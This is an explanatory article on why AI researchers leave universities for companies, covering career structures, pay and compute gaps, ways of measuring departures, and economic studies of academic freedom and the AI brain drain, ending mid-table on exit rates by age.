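# Why AI researchers leave universities for companies and other work, and why some stay

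## How research careers in AI work in universities and companies

The main employers of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers are universities and companies. Universities employ professors, postdocs and PhD students, who teach and publish their results. Companies, from small start-ups to Google and Microsoft, employ researchers to build models and products, and some of these researchers also publish. People have always moved between the two, but since about 2012 they have moved mainly towards companies. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), which matched researchers' publications to government employment records, found that the share of AI researchers in the United States working outside universities rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Explanations for the shift include higher pay, access to far larger computers, the pressure to publish and the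 culture of university labs. Judging these explanations requires knowing what each kind of career involves and what people count as "leaving".

### The academic path

A PhD in computing takes about five or six years in the United States. A committee of professors admits the student, mostly on grades, recommendation letters and any research done so far. The student then has to pass the department's qualifying examination and, at the end, defend a thesis before a small panel of professors. The adviser matters more than any committee during the PhD, because the adviser suggests the problems, co-authors the papers and often pays the student. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, the main yearly count of computing departments in the United States and Canada, received answers from 141 of the 226 departments and schools invited. In its funding data, tabulated in the association's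 *Graduate Support*, US departments reported that outside grants paid for about 60% of research assistantships, while universities paid for nearly all teaching assistantships. A student on a research assistantship therefore usually depends on the adviser's success in winning grants.

Graduate research assistants earn modest stipends. UW–Madison's *Approved graduate assistant stipend rates for 2026 2027 fiscal year* sets the minimum for a half-time research assistant at $37,417 over twelve months, or $30,614 for the academic year. The academic-year figure is a little above the median nine-month stipend for research assistants in US computer science departments, which was about $27,400 in 2025–26. Private universities paid roughly $12,000 more than public ones.

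Many graduates then take a postdoc, a temporary research job of one to three years. Usually a single professor with grant money makes the hire, based on the candidate's papers and the adviser's recommendation. Postdocs used to be optional in computing but are becoming less so. Of the 218 newly hired assistant professors in the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*, 38% came from a recent postdoc, 34% from another university, and only 17% straight from a PhD.

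An assistant professorship is the first rung of the tenure track. A search committee reads the applications, the department's professors interview a handful of candidates and vote, and a dean approves the offer. The new professor then has some five to seven years to build a case for tenure, a permanent post. For the review itself the department asks senior researchers at other universities to write letters comparing the candidate with others of the same age and field. The department votes on the letters, the publication list, the citations, the grants and the teaching record, after which a college committee, the dean and the provost or president each take a view and can overrule the level below. A candidate who fails normally gets one more year and has to go. At research universities the papers and the letters weigh most, and good teaching seldom rescues a thin research record. (Other countries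 order these steps differently, and some give permanent posts much earlier or much later.)

In July 2025 the median US assistant professor in computing earned $131,032 for nine months' work, and the median full professor $203,943, according to the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Salaries*. Many also earn consulting fees or summer pay from grants.

### Conference papers as credit

Journal articles are the papers that count in most sciences, but Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) point out in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* that the most prestigious venues in computer science are often conferences. The three most influential in AI are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Researchers submit full papers by a fixed deadline, anonymous referees score them, and a more senior researcher, in effect an editor, accepts or rejects them.

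ICLR publishes its reviews, in which three or four referees rate each paper from 1 to 10, where 5 means a marginal reject and 6 a marginal accept. Editors accepted more than 80% of papers averaging above 6.5 and rejected most of those below 5. Between those scores, the decision depends a good deal on the editor. In 2014 NeurIPS tested how consistent its reviewing was by sending some papers through review twice, and one set of reviewers rejected about 60% of the papers that the other had accepted.

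Noise of that size matters more to a PhD student with three papers than to a professor with sixty, whose good and bad luck averages out. But hiring committees, and increasingly companies, have to judge the student on those three papers, because citations take years to build up and recommendation letters come from people with an interest in the outcome.

### The company path

Companies hire researchers under two broad titles. Research scientists propose and test new methods, and usually have a PhD. Research or software engineers build the systems that run the experiments. Conference papers matter mainly for research scientist jobs. Miserocchi and colleagues found that people with more AI conference papers at graduation were more likely to start as research scientists and less likely to start as engineers. Job advertisements for research scientists often list publications as a preferred qualification.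 The two roles are less distinct at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of these labs give scientists and engineers the same title.

Company researchers do not have tenure. A manager assigns or approves their work, reviews it once or twice a year, and promotes people largely for their contribution to the company's goals. Researchers' freedom varies widely, from teams that choose their own questions to teams that serve one product, and a company can close either kind at short notice.

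Companies pay researchers in salary, bonus and stock. The stock typically vests, meaning that employees come to own it in instalments over several years and forfeit the rest if they leave early. It may end up worth several times the salary or, if a start-up fails, nothing. Stock also makes company pay hard to measure. Akcigit and colleagues' records included vested shares and exercised options but not options that employees still held, so their figures for the best-paid researchers are probably too low.

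Only a small minority of AI researchers receive the sums that make the news. VnExpress' *Computer science PhD salaries projected to drop again in 2026* reported an average salary of $117,375 for new engineering PhDs, based on a survey of 150 employers, with computer science slightly higher. An assistant professor earns more than that in nine months, but few new PhDs have that option. The university job they can usually get is a postdoc, which pays a median of about $66,500, so even an ordinary company salary is nearly double.

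Companies also offer compute (the processing power needed to train and study models) and data from products with millions of users. The technology news site The Information described graduate students scrounging for the specialised chips that companies buy by the hundred thousand. Parekh quotes the article at length in *AI*, a newsletter post about the hiring contest.

Researchers who join a company give up control over their results. The company normally owns what its employees invent, and they need its permission before submitting a paper. Some labs grant it almost routinely. Frontier labs keep much of what they know about training their best models secret, so a researcher there may do excellent work that no outsider can read, cite or discuss in a recommendation letter. That makes it harder to return to the tenure track later.

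### Arrangements in between

A researcher can work for a company without permanently leaving a university. A professor on a leave of absence works elsewhere, usually for a year or two, while the university holds the post open. Fei-Fei Li took leave from Stanford to lead AI work at Google Cloud. A researcher with a dual appointment holds both jobs at once and splits the week and the pay between them. Yann LeCun gave up full-time academic work at New York University to direct Meta's AI research laboratory, but kept a professorship at the university.

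Several academics told The Information that dual appointments are becoming more common, but Stefano Ermon of Stanford said that his university wants people "100% committed to academia". Some doctoral students in London, Paris and Tel Aviv have a similar arrangement, working in Meta's laboratory while studying at a local university.

Consulting is the least demanding way for professors to work with companies while keeping their university jobs. Many US universities let professors spend about one day a week on outside work, provided they disclose it. Professors can also start a company in that time or while on leave, and may later leave the university entirely. Geoffrey Hinton and two of his graduate students at the University of Toronto sold the company that grew out of their lab to Google in 2013, and all three joined Google.

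### Three measures of leaving

"AI researchers are leaving academia" can refer to three different quantities.

The placement share is the share of new PhDs whose first job is in a given sector. Graduates who go straight to companies never took up an academic career, so "leaving" is a slightly odd word for what they do. In the Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs*, 61.7% of the 2025 graduates of US departments whose job was known went to industry. The departments didn't know where 578 of their 2,093 graduates had gone. If all of those went to companies, the true share would be 72%, and if none did, 45%. Miserocchi and colleagues look at graduates three years after the degree, because a first job as a postdoc is a poor guide to where someone will settle. The academic share can also fall without any change in preferences, if departments produce more PhDs while universities hire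 the same number.

The exit rate is the share of researchers employed in academia who move to another sector in a given year. Akcigit and colleagues count researchers as having left when their highest-paying job is no longer at a university or college. This includes professors on leave at Google and those with dual appointments whose company pays more than the university. The rate counts moves to hospitals as well as to technology companies such as Meta. About 70% of those who left were still in industry five years later, which suggests that a sizeable minority returned to academia.

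Faculty loss is a professor's departure from a department for any reason, including retirement or a move to another university. Departments report their own losses, and only 20 of the 267 in the 2025 survey were moves to non-academic jobs. The measure excludes PhD students and postdocs. It also excludes professors whom departments tried but failed to hire. Departments tried to hire 388 assistant professors that year and filled 303 of the posts.

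A hypothetical department shows how much the three can differ. It has 40 professors and 20 postdocs and staff researchers, replaces everyone who leaves, and graduates 20 PhDs a year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| New PhDs who join companies | 8 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| **Placement share, industry** | **40%** | **60%** |
| Professors who join companies | 2 | 0 |
| Postdocs and staff who join companies | 4 | 3 |
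| **Exit rate** | **6 of 60, or 10%** | **3 of 60, or 5%** |
| Professors who retire | 1 | 3 |
| Professors who move to another university | 1 | 1 |
| **Faculty loss** | **4 of 40** | **4 of 40** |

Between the two years, the placement share rises by half, the exit rate halves and faculty loss stays the same. A journalist could cite a correct figure to report that companies are taking more of the department's researchers, that they are taking fewer, or that nothing has changed. In real data the measures can also overlap, because a PhD student on the university payroll who has published a paper and then joins a company can count in both the placement share and the exit rate.

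### The selection effect and how researchers try to remove it

If researchers who join companies publish less than those who stay at universities, the move may have caused the difference, or the two groups may have already differed. The second possibility is called a selection effect, and there is good reason to expect one in AI. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, an analysis of publication records, found that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to leave for companies. These researchers would have had unusual careers even if they had stayed.

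The usual remedy is a difference-in-differences comparison. It measures how much the movers changed, and subtracts how much a similar control group changed over the same period:

effect = (movers after − movers before) − (controls after − controls before)

In an invented example, researchers who joined companies published six papers a year before the move and three after it, while researchers who changed universities went from five to four. Comparing the two groups only after their moves gives a gap of one paper, which understates the effect of joining a company because the company group started ahead. Looking only at the company group gives a fall of three, which overstates the effect because changing jobs itself lowers output. The difference-in-differences estimate is (3 − 6) − (4 − 5) = −2, a fall of two papers a year.

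Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who moved from universities to companies with researchers of the same age and field who moved between universities in the same year. This controls for whatever goes with being willing to change jobs, but not for whatever makes one person choose a company and another a university. Researchers who change universities also include both rising stars and people who expected to be refused tenure.

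The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the move, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether the groups were changing at the same rate before the move. Akcigit and colleagues found no evidence of a difference. Miserocchi and colleagues compared people joining the largest technology firms with people entering the tenure track, and found that output was rising faster beforehand among those who joined the firms. The measured drop after the move would be too large if those researchers had been writing extra papers to get hired, and too small if their output would have kept rising faster anyway. Miserocchi and colleagues could not determine which was the case.

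Even a clean estimate of this kind measures what happens after people move and does little to explain why they moved. Claims about motive have their own selection problem. A former PhD student may blame an overbearing adviser for the decision to join a company, and may be right. But to show that such advisers generally drive people out, one would also have to find out how many of the students who stayed had similar advisers.

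## Before 2012: why scientists were expected to accept lower pay for academic freedom

Before companies hired AI researchers in large numbers, economists who studied scientists mostly wondered why so many stayed in universities when companies paid more. In *Twins or Strangers?*, Sauermann and Stephan (2010) used a 2003 US government survey of 5,018 life and physical scientists with PhDs and found that those in companies earned about $25,000 a year more on average than those in universities. The usual explanation was that academics accept lower salaries in exchange for the freedom to choose their own problems and publish what they find. Labour economists call this pay difference a compensating differential, and use the same idea to explain why night shifts pay more than day shifts.

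The survey gives this explanation some support. Among academics, 78% were very satisfied with their independence, compared with 51% of company scientists. But that is still about half of the company scientists, and 62% of them had published at least one article in the previous five years. Independence was also very important to more of the academics (81%) than of the company scientists (61%). Part of the $25,000 may therefore reflect who chose each sector (a selection effect) rather than how much pay any one person would give up for freedom.

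### Stern's job offers

Measuring how much pay scientists give up for academic freedom requires knowing what the same scientist could earn with and without it. Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, compared job offers, because biologists finishing a postdoc sometimes receive several at once, with different salaries and publishing rules. Stern, an economist then at MIT, surveyed postdocs whose funding was about to end at four American research institutions, visitors to two biology job fairs, and biologists who had posted their CVs online. After dropping non-research jobs and people with a single offer, Stern had 66 biologists with 166 offers. The offers came from established companies, start-ups, government laboratories, hospitals and universities, and the average salary was a little over $60,000.

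Stern then compared each biologist's offers only with that person's other offers. Jobs that allowed publishing paid about a quarter less, or roughly $15,000 on an average offer. (The summary gives 25%, and the main estimate is 27%.)

When Stern compared all the offers without regard to who had received them, the discount disappeared, and jobs that allowed publishing paid very slightly more. This is because the comparison ignored differences in the scientists' ability. Suppose a strong candidate can choose between $75,000 with publishing and $100,000 without, and a weaker one between $45,000 with and $60,000 without. Each would give up a quarter of the higher salary to publish. But someone who saw only the strong candidate's publishing job and the weaker candidate's non-publishing job would conclude that publishing jobs pay $15,000 more. Stern expected something like this, because companies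 that let their staff publish have the most to gain from hiring the best scientists.

A company can also benefit when its scientists publish, because people who take part in a field hear about discoveries earlier. If it passes on some of that benefit as higher salaries, the one-quarter pay difference understates how much scientists value publishing.

More than 90% of the jobs allowed publishing, so the headline estimate rests on perhaps a dozen offers that did not. When Stern left out university jobs, the discount shrank and became only marginally significant. Stern had also asked how strongly each employer rewarded publishing, on a five-point scale, and this measure held up better. Among the non-academic offers, those at the top of the scale paid about 20% less than those at the bottom. Stern conceded that biologists with PhDs might be an extreme case.

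The discount may also fade over a career. Agarwal and Ohyama (2012), in *Industry or Academia, Basic or Applied?*, followed the earnings of American scientists from 1995 to 2006. Among company scientists, any discount for doing basic rather than applied research was confined to the first few years. The pay of basic researchers in universities also eventually caught up with company pay, which a new PhD comparing starting salaries would not see.

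### Scientists who would stop publishing for nothing

Stern's quarter is an average, so some scientists may not accept lower pay at all. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates who were about to look for work. Some would not give up publishing for almost any amount of extra pay. But among those most likely to seek research jobs in companies, over a third would give it up for no extra pay.

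In an earlier study, *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach measured such a price by asking 1,400 junior life scientists what salary they would need from companies that differed only in their rules on publishing. The answers varied widely, and some scientists seemed to regard publishing as a burden.

This means a company can keep its results secret without paying a premium, as long as it can fill its posts with scientists who don't mind. It has to pay more if it needs more scientists than that, or better ones. In the 2014 survey, candidates who rated their own ability highly or had trained at leading universities wanted more extra pay to give up publishing. They also cost more to hire even when the job allowed publishing. The scientists most attracted by freedom were therefore expensive, although Stern had thought of it as a way for companies to hire good scientists cheaply.

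People also sort themselves between universities and companies before any employer makes an offer. *A taste for science?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010) found that PhD students who preferred company jobs had weaker academic tastes, and cared more about salary and access to resources, than those who preferred universities.

I would call this a partial correction to Stern. It shows convincingly that scientists' tastes differ, but it is less reliable on how much pay they would give up, because survey respondents lose nothing by their answers, whereas Stern's biologists were choosing between real offers. It also matters why people want to publish. Someone who publishes to advance science may accept lower pay permanently, while someone who publishes to impress the next employer is accepting lower pay now for higher pay later, and will leave when a better offer comes.

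### A model of when research moves to companies

If scientists accept less money in return for freedom, universities can do research more cheaply than companies. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, used this to explain which research belongs in universities and which in companies. Since around 1960, economists had justified public funding by arguing that companies do too little basic research because they cannot charge everyone who benefits from a discovery. Aghion and colleagues noted that this justifies government funding but not doing the research in universities, since a government could subsidise companies instead. Their own explanation depends on who decides what a scientist works on.

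In the model, a product needs several stages of research, and each stage has to succeed before the next can begin. At every stage, a scientist can take a useful approach, which succeeds with probability p, or an alternative that does nothing for the product but may be more interesting. The scientist learns which approach is more appealing only after seeing the problem, and prefers the useful one with probability α. A university lets the scientist choose, while a company requires the useful approach. A scientist at a company who would have preferred the alternative suffers a loss worth z in salary. Since this happens with probability 1 − α, the company has to pay (1 − α)z more than the university salary, w.

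Let V be the value of succeeding at this stage. At the last stage V is the value of the finished product, and at earlier stages it is the expected profit from carrying on. With one scientist at work, the expected gains are:

company: pV − w − (1 − α)z

university: αpV − w

The company does better when its gain from keeping the scientist on the useful approach, (1 − α)pV, is greater than the extra salary this costs, (1 − α)z. This simplifies to pV > z.

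If p = 0.5, α = 0.4 and the salary difference is $100,000, then z is about $167,000, and the company does better once V exceeds $100,000 ÷ (0.5 × 0.6), or about $333,000. Suppose the university pays $40,000 and the company $140,000. When success is worth $300,000, the university's expected gain is $20,000 and the company's is $10,000, so the work should stay in the university. When success is worth $3 million, the company's expected gain is $1.36 million and the university's is $560,000, because the salary difference is small compared with the expected loss from letting the scientist switch to more interesting work.

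To find out where a whole project should be done, one starts at the last stage and works backwards. The expected gain at each stage becomes the V of the stage before it. With the same invented salaries and probabilities, a four-stage project comes out like this:

| Stage | Product worth $4 million | Product worth $8 million |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (last) | Company, gain $1,860,000 | Company, gain $3,860,000 |
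| 3 | Company, gain $790,000 | Company, gain $1,790,000 |
| 2 | Company, gain $255,000 | Company, gain $755,000 |
| 1 | University, gain $11,000 | Company, gain $237,500 |

A company would lose money on the first stage of the $4 million product, so without a university nobody would start. If the product were worth $8 million, a company would do that stage too. The model's main prediction about timing is that companies should enter at earlier stages when the final product becomes more valuable. They should also enter earlier if scientists are less bothered by being directed (a smaller z). Work that has moved to a company should never move back, because it becomes more valuable with each completed stage.

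All of this describes where research would best be done. Companies may enter sooner than that, because they will buy an idea as soon as they can make any profit from it. In the example a company breaks even when V is $280,000, so between $280,000 and $333,000 it would take over work that a university could do at a better return. Aghion and colleagues worked out an eight-stage case in which each employer can hire as many scientists as it likes. The first three stages belong in a university. If a company takes over as soon as it can, after the first stage, it hires few scientists at its higher salaries, and the project's chance of success falls from 7.8% to 4.4%. (University scientists cost nothing in that case, which exaggerates the difference.)

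In a further version of the model, the alternative approach sometimes opens up a new line of research that a company would never pursue because the payoff is too far away. The model therefore predicts that an idea will lead to more varied work in universities than in a company. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) tested a similar prediction. When agreements by the US National Institutes of Health made certain genetically engineered mice more freely available, follow-on research with those mice increased, largely because researchers explored more varied paths. This supports the argument for openness, but it is weaker evidence about freedom because the scientists' employers stayed the same.

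### Why a company cannot simply promise freedom

Aghion and colleagues argue that a company could not save on salaries by offering academic freedom itself, because scientists would have no reason to believe the offer. Once it is clear which approach is useful, the company will want the scientist to take it, and can force the scientist to do so by buying only the equipment that approach needs. University administrators don't share in the profits, so they have little reason to interfere. On this view, tenure works as a promise that the employer cannot easily break.

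Some companies give researchers freedom too. Aghion and colleagues mention that 3M and Google let certain employees spend a day a week on their own interests. They explain that supervision takes effort, so a manager who doesn't know enough about a project to direct it will leave the scientist alone. As the project gets closer to a product, learning about it becomes worth the effort, so the company directs its scientists more tightly and has to pay them more. A researcher who joins a company for its freedom may therefore lose some of it as the work nears a product.

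The weakest part of the theory is probably the size of the pay difference. Aghion and colleagues took their figure of 20% to 30% of salary from Stern, and admitted that this was significant but not enormous. They argued that it understates the advantage of universities, because Stern could only observe people who were willing to consider both kinds of job. Others might refuse a company job at any salary, so only a university could hire them. This is plausible, and Sauermann and Roach found some people who would not give up publishing for almost any salary. But they also found others whom a company could hire without paying a premium.

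### Why PhD students lost interest in academic careers

These studies treat a taste for academic work as something people bring with them, but it can also change during a PhD. An earlier survey by Sauermann and Roach, *Science PhD Career Preferences* (2012), found that 39% of life science students early in their PhD thought a research career as a professor extremely attractive, compared with 33% of those near the end. But these were different students, so the gap could have come from differences between the two groups.

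Roach and Sauermann (2017), in *The declining interest in an academic career*, surveyed 854 science and engineering students at 39 American research universities in February 2010, when the students were in their first or second year, and again three years later. Only 30% of the people first contacted had replied, and 40% of the relevant group replied to the follow-up, although those who didn't reply to the follow-up had not differed noticeably in their career interests from those who did.

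Students were asked to rate how attractive they found various careers, leaving aside job availability. At the start, 80% were interested in a research career as a professor. Three years later, 55% of the whole group were still interested and 25% no longer were, a loss of nearly a third of those interested at the start. Another 5% had become interested, and 15% never were. Most of those who lost interest rated the career much lower than before, with their average falling from 4.3 to 2.2 out of 5.

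To find out why, Roach and Sauermann compared how the answers of the two groups had changed.

| | Kept interest, 2010 → 2013 | Lost interest, 2010 → 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected chance that a PhD in their field gets a faculty research job | 49% → 34% | 49% → 29% |
| Expected years of postdoc before a faculty job | 2.8 → 3.1 | 3.0 → 3.3 |
| Think research funding is readily available | 38% → 15% | 36% → 15% |
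| Say salary is important | 79% → 80% | 78% → 80% |
| Interested in basic research | 92% → 92% | 87% → 53% |
| Say freedom to choose projects is important | 92% → 88% | 86% → 61% |
| Interested in commercialising research | 42% → 38% | 44% → 55% |
| Own research ability, out of 10 | 6.4 → 7.0 | 6.0 → 6.0 |
| Published papers | 1.0 → 2.7 | 0.8 → 2.3 |

The shortage of academic jobs doesn't explain why some students lost interest in academic careers and others didn't. Both groups became much more pessimistic about faculty jobs and research funding, by similar amounts. The students who lost interest were slightly more pessimistic about jobs by the end, but the difference in how far the two groups' expectations fell was not statistically significant. Roach and Sauermann also checked whether bad news about jobs mattered more to students who had been only mildly keen. Nearly 40% of these students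 lost interest, against 22% of the very keen, but their views of the job market did not predict which of them would. Salary and the number of papers did not explain the difference either.

Students who lost interest in academic careers had become much less keen on basic research and on choosing their own projects, and somewhat keener on turning research into products. They had also stopped thinking of themselves as improving relative to their peers, while the other students had grown more confident. Michael Roach told the Cornell news office, in Kelley's *One-Third of PhDs Lose Interest in Academic Careers*, that such students are "not being forced out of academia and into less desirable jobs". The researchers advised companies to stop imitating universities when recruiting them. Offering freedom in exchange for lower pay, the trade behind Stern's discount, would have little appeal to people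 who no longer care much about freedom.

There are two reasons for caution. Cause and effect could run the other way, since a student who decides against becoming a professor may then persuade themselves that freedom was never that important. Students taking the survey were also told to ignore job availability, so it is unsurprising that it had little to do with their answers. The study shows that many students stop wanting the job, but not how many still want it and leave because they can't get it. Roach and Sauermann accept that there must be some.

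Among the panel's 87 computer science students, 15% lost interest in academia and 8% gained interest. In the other fields, 24% to 30% lost interest. The comparison is weak because the 15% represents only 13 people, but it gives no sign that computing students were unusually disillusioned with academia just before AI hiring took off.

### How far this applies to AI

These studies included very few people similar to AI researchers. Stern studied biologists, Sauermann and Stephan left out computer scientists, and Roach and Sauermann had too few of them to analyse separately. The larger problem is that pay and equipment differed only moderately between sectors in the fields the studies covered.

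In the model, the supply of scientists is unlimited, so a company pays just enough to make up for lost freedom. When several companies compete for the same few people, as they later did in AI, they also pay for scarcity, and the pay gap no longer measures what freedom is worth. A researcher's taste for freedom also matters much less. A biologist who values publishing at $15,000 a year will turn down an extra $10,000 but not an extra $200,000. If tastes in AI are like those Stern measured, almost anyone who gets an offer of that size should take it. Researchers who stay in universities must then either value freedom far more than Stern's biologists did or never have had such an offer, and none of these studies shows which.

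The model leaves out equipment by giving the useful approach the same chance of success in universities and companies. That was a reasonable simplification at the time. Agarwal and Ohyama calculated that in 2003 American universities spent about $140,000 on research for each scientist doing basic work, while companies spent only $60,000. For applied work, universities spent $60,000 and companies $100,000. In AI, companies came to have far more compute than universities. Suppose that in the earlier example the useful approach still succeeds half the time in a company, but only a tenth of the time in a university because it lacks computers. The company then does better once success is worth about $217,000, down from $333,000 in the original example. So companies could move into earlier stages of AI research because the products have become more valuable, as in the model, or because universities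 can no longer do the experiments, and the movement would look the same in both cases.

Limited access to compute can also restrict academic freedom. A professor is free to study any question, including how the largest models behave during training, but may have no means of training one. A company job could give a researcher interested in that question more freedom in practice, even if a manager assigns the projects. Such a researcher might leave a university for the same pay or less.

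## 2012 to 2021: companies hire AI researchers, and what employment records show

In 2012 a program called AlexNet won the ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest in recognising what is in a photograph, with far fewer errors than earlier programs. Geoffrey Hinton and his Toronto graduate students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever had built it as a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting millions of numerical connections. Training it required millions of labelled photographs, fast graphics chips, and people who knew how to make the training work. Companies could get chips and data more easily than universities could, but many of the people who knew how to train these networks were professors and their students.

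The hiring began within months. In 2013 Google bought their start-up, and Facebook, now Meta, put Yann LeCun in charge of its AI laboratory. In 2015 Uber, which wanted driverless cars, hired 40 people, including research professors, from one robotics laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, as Metz (2019) reported in *The New York Times*.

### How many professors left

Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, tried to count every AI professor at a North American university who took a company job or founded a start-up between 2004 and 2018. They searched LinkedIn for professors who mentioned AI and for the names of reviewers at three large AI conferences, which gave 14,532 profiles. They removed people who had never held a tenured or tenure-track post, then checked the remaining 4,086 by hand for moves to a company or company jobs held alongside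 a university one.

Their first draft, which Metz reported in 2019, counted 221 professors, of whom 153 had left outright and 68 had kept a part-time university role. The 2022 version has 211, of whom 141 left outright and 70 kept a university post. Of the 211, 149 joined companies and 62 founded AI start-ups. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind hired 22, Amazon 16 and Microsoft 12, and banks such as Morgan Stanley and JP Morgan also hired some. Carnegie Mellon lost 16 tenured professors, the most of any university.

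Only one professor left in 2004, but 40 left in each of 2017 and 2018. The share that left depends on who counts as an AI professor. Forty departures a year is about 1% of all 4,086 LinkedIn profiles. Gofman and Jin also used a ranking website that identifies AI professors from their papers, and found an average of seven at each of 84 universities. Forty departures is nearly 7% of those 590 or so professors. The LinkedIn group is probably too broad, and the estimate of 590 leaves out other universities and the field's growth by 2018, so the true figure lay somewhere in between. The LinkedIn search also missed some professors. When Gofman and Jin checked four universities, it had found 71% of the AI professors. If that holds elsewhere, about 300 professors left in all.

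The leavers' share of citations rose faster than one would expect from the number who left. From 2005 to 2011, the professors who left in a given year accounted for about 5% of all citations to AI professors at their universities. By 2018 the share was almost 19%. These figures overstate what universities lost, because they include only universities that lost somebody and because a third of the leavers kept a university post.

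Gofman and Jin think it unlikely that anything inside academia caused the departures, and they point to how much professors could gain outside. The professors' start-ups raised $23 million on average in under two years, and other companies had bought a fifth of them. OpenAI, then a non-profit, paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016. But Gofman and Jin didn't compare the working lives of professors who left with those of professors who stayed, and LinkedIn profiles don't show whether a professor left for the stock or because they were worn out by grant applications.

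### What happened to the students

Gofman and Jin mainly wanted to know whether students suffer when universities lose AI professors, and they measured this by how many graduates went on to found AI start-ups. They found 504 such founders who had graduated from the 84 universities between 2010 and 2018, using Crunchbase, a database of young companies. For each university and graduating year, they calculated the share of AI professors who had left annually over the previous six years. They tested whether a university produced fewer founders than usual after heavier losses, allowing for national trends.

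Universities that lost more tenured AI professors had fewer graduates who founded start-ups. An increase of one standard deviation in tenured departures, or 2 percentage points a year, was associated with about 5% fewer founders. In a department with seven AI professors, that is roughly one extra departure every six years. One standard deviation more tenured departures four to six years before a founder graduated was also associated with a 20% drop in early funding, or about $1.7 million per start-up.

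The 5% effect is modest, and the estimate in the 2019 draft was 13%. The average university in the sample produced two AI founders every three years, so a 5% drop means less than one fewer founder a decade. The effect was stronger in the ten highest-ranked computer science departments and for professors working on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers.

Companies do not choose professors at random, so a third factor, such as a boom in the local technology industry, could have both drawn away professors and discouraged student start-ups. Gofman and Jin had no experiment that could rule this out, so they checked alternative explanations individually. A local boom should also have affected other software start-ups, but departures of AI professors had no measurable effect on how many of these the university's graduates founded or how much money the companies raised. A local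 explanation is also less likely because 87% of the AI founders started their companies in a different city from their university.

The number of founders fell mainly when professors had left four to six years before graduation, which for most students means before they enrolled. This timing does not fit the explanation that professors took their best students with them, because those losses should show up soon after a departure, when the professor still knows the students. Gofman and Jin also tested whether good applicants avoided universities that had lost well-known professors. They collected the names of 424 winners of prestigious PhD fellowships and found no drop in the number enrolling after departures.

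Gofman and Jin think the remaining explanation is lost teaching, with students who arrive after an expert has left learning less about AI. They kept this as the most consistent explanation in the version published in the *Journal of Finance* (2024). *The AI brain drain* (Gofman, 2021) adds support. The effect on start-ups disappeared when a university replaced a departed professor with someone of similar standing, and grew when the replacement came from a lower-ranked university or had no tenure. Gofman also found that part-time departures were worse for students than complete ones. This may be because a professor who keeps a post prevents the university from filling it, or because the professors allowed to keep a post are the most prominent ones, whose absence would hurt students most anyway.

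A less gloomy explanation is that the students got good jobs. Joshua Graff Zivin, an economist at the University of California, San Diego, told Metz that students who don't found companies may be working in AI "in other ways". Gofman and Jin considered a version of this, in which companies that hire a professor then start recruiting from the same university. They answered that companies already know the top universities well, yet the effect is largest there. This is probably the weakest step in their argument, because a company can recruit harder from a university it already knows. In the same years, young AI researchers were moving to large companies at a rising rate, which could reduce the number of start-ups even if students were taught just as well.

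### What payroll records cover

University researchers include postdocs, staff researchers and PhD students as well as professors. To cover all of them, Akcigit and colleagues took authors listed in Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of publications, and looked for them in the payroll data behind US unemployment insurance. They counted a match when someone with the author's name lived within about 50 miles of the institution on the paper and appeared on its payroll within two years of publication. They matched 63% of author–paper pairs and identified 42,000 AI researchers, whom they could follow from 2001 to 2021. Unlike publication lists, payrolls still include people who have stopped publishing.

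The definition of an AI researcher is broad, covering anyone who has published mostly in one of seven fields, which include data science and mathematical optimisation as well as machine learning and computer vision. People enter the data with their first paper and are still counted as AI researchers even if they never publish another. Someone who published once as a student in 2005 and has managed a sales team ever since is counted as an AI researcher in industry. This may be why industry's share of AI researchers rose from 48% to 68% between 2001 and 2019, while its share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32%. Its share of AI patents rose from 86% to 95% over the same period.

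Employment records show that the number of AI researchers in academia grew from about 3,800 in the early 2000s to 12,000 around 2020. The number in industry grew about twice as fast, from 3,500 to 22,500.

People leaving universities can explain only part of industry's growth. Between the periods labelled 2010 and 2015, the number of AI researchers in industry rose by 8,000, or 1,600 a year. Universities had at most 11,000 AI researchers at the time. Even at 3.4% a year, the highest departure rate in the data, they would have supplied about 370 people a year, less than a quarter of the increase. The rest were already in industry when they first appeared in the records as researchers. Some wrote their first paper at a company. Others were students whose papers came out after graduation, or whose stipends were not paid through a payroll.

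### Pay at the top and in the middle

Akcigit and colleagues measured pay after inflation, in 2015 dollars, so the figures are comparable across the two decades.

| Annual earnings needed to be in the | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1%, industry | $595,000 | $1.94 million |
| Top 1%, academia | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Top 10%, industry | $236,300 | $517,300 |
| Top 10%, academia | $183,500 | $185,700 |

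The pay gap between the top 1% of AI researchers in industry and the top 1% in academia grew from $294,000 to about $1.5 million, a rise of about 400%. Among scientists in all fields, the same gap grew by 75%. Most of the rise in AI came after 2010, as companies began competing for people who could train neural networks.

Only about 225 of the 22,500 people earned such sums, and some of them may have been executives or traders who had once published in AI. Between 2011 and 2021, men earned an average of $158,000 in industry and $93,000 in academia, and women earned $113,000 and $77,000. On average, company researchers therefore earned about 1.5 to 1.7 times as much as academic ones, compared with about five times as much at the top 1% mark.

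Average pay for academic AI researchers fell by 22% after inflation between 2001 and 2021, while average faculty salaries across all subjects hardly changed. Akcigit and colleagues think average pay in AI fell because the growing field took in more PhD students and part-time lecturers, who earn less than professors.

### Exit rates by age

The exit rate roughly doubled over the two decades in every age group, but younger researchers left about six times as often as older ones. The last column below projects the 2021 rate over ten years, assuming it stays constant and nobody returns.

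| | Early 2000s | About 2010 | 2021 | Gone after ten years at the 2021 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
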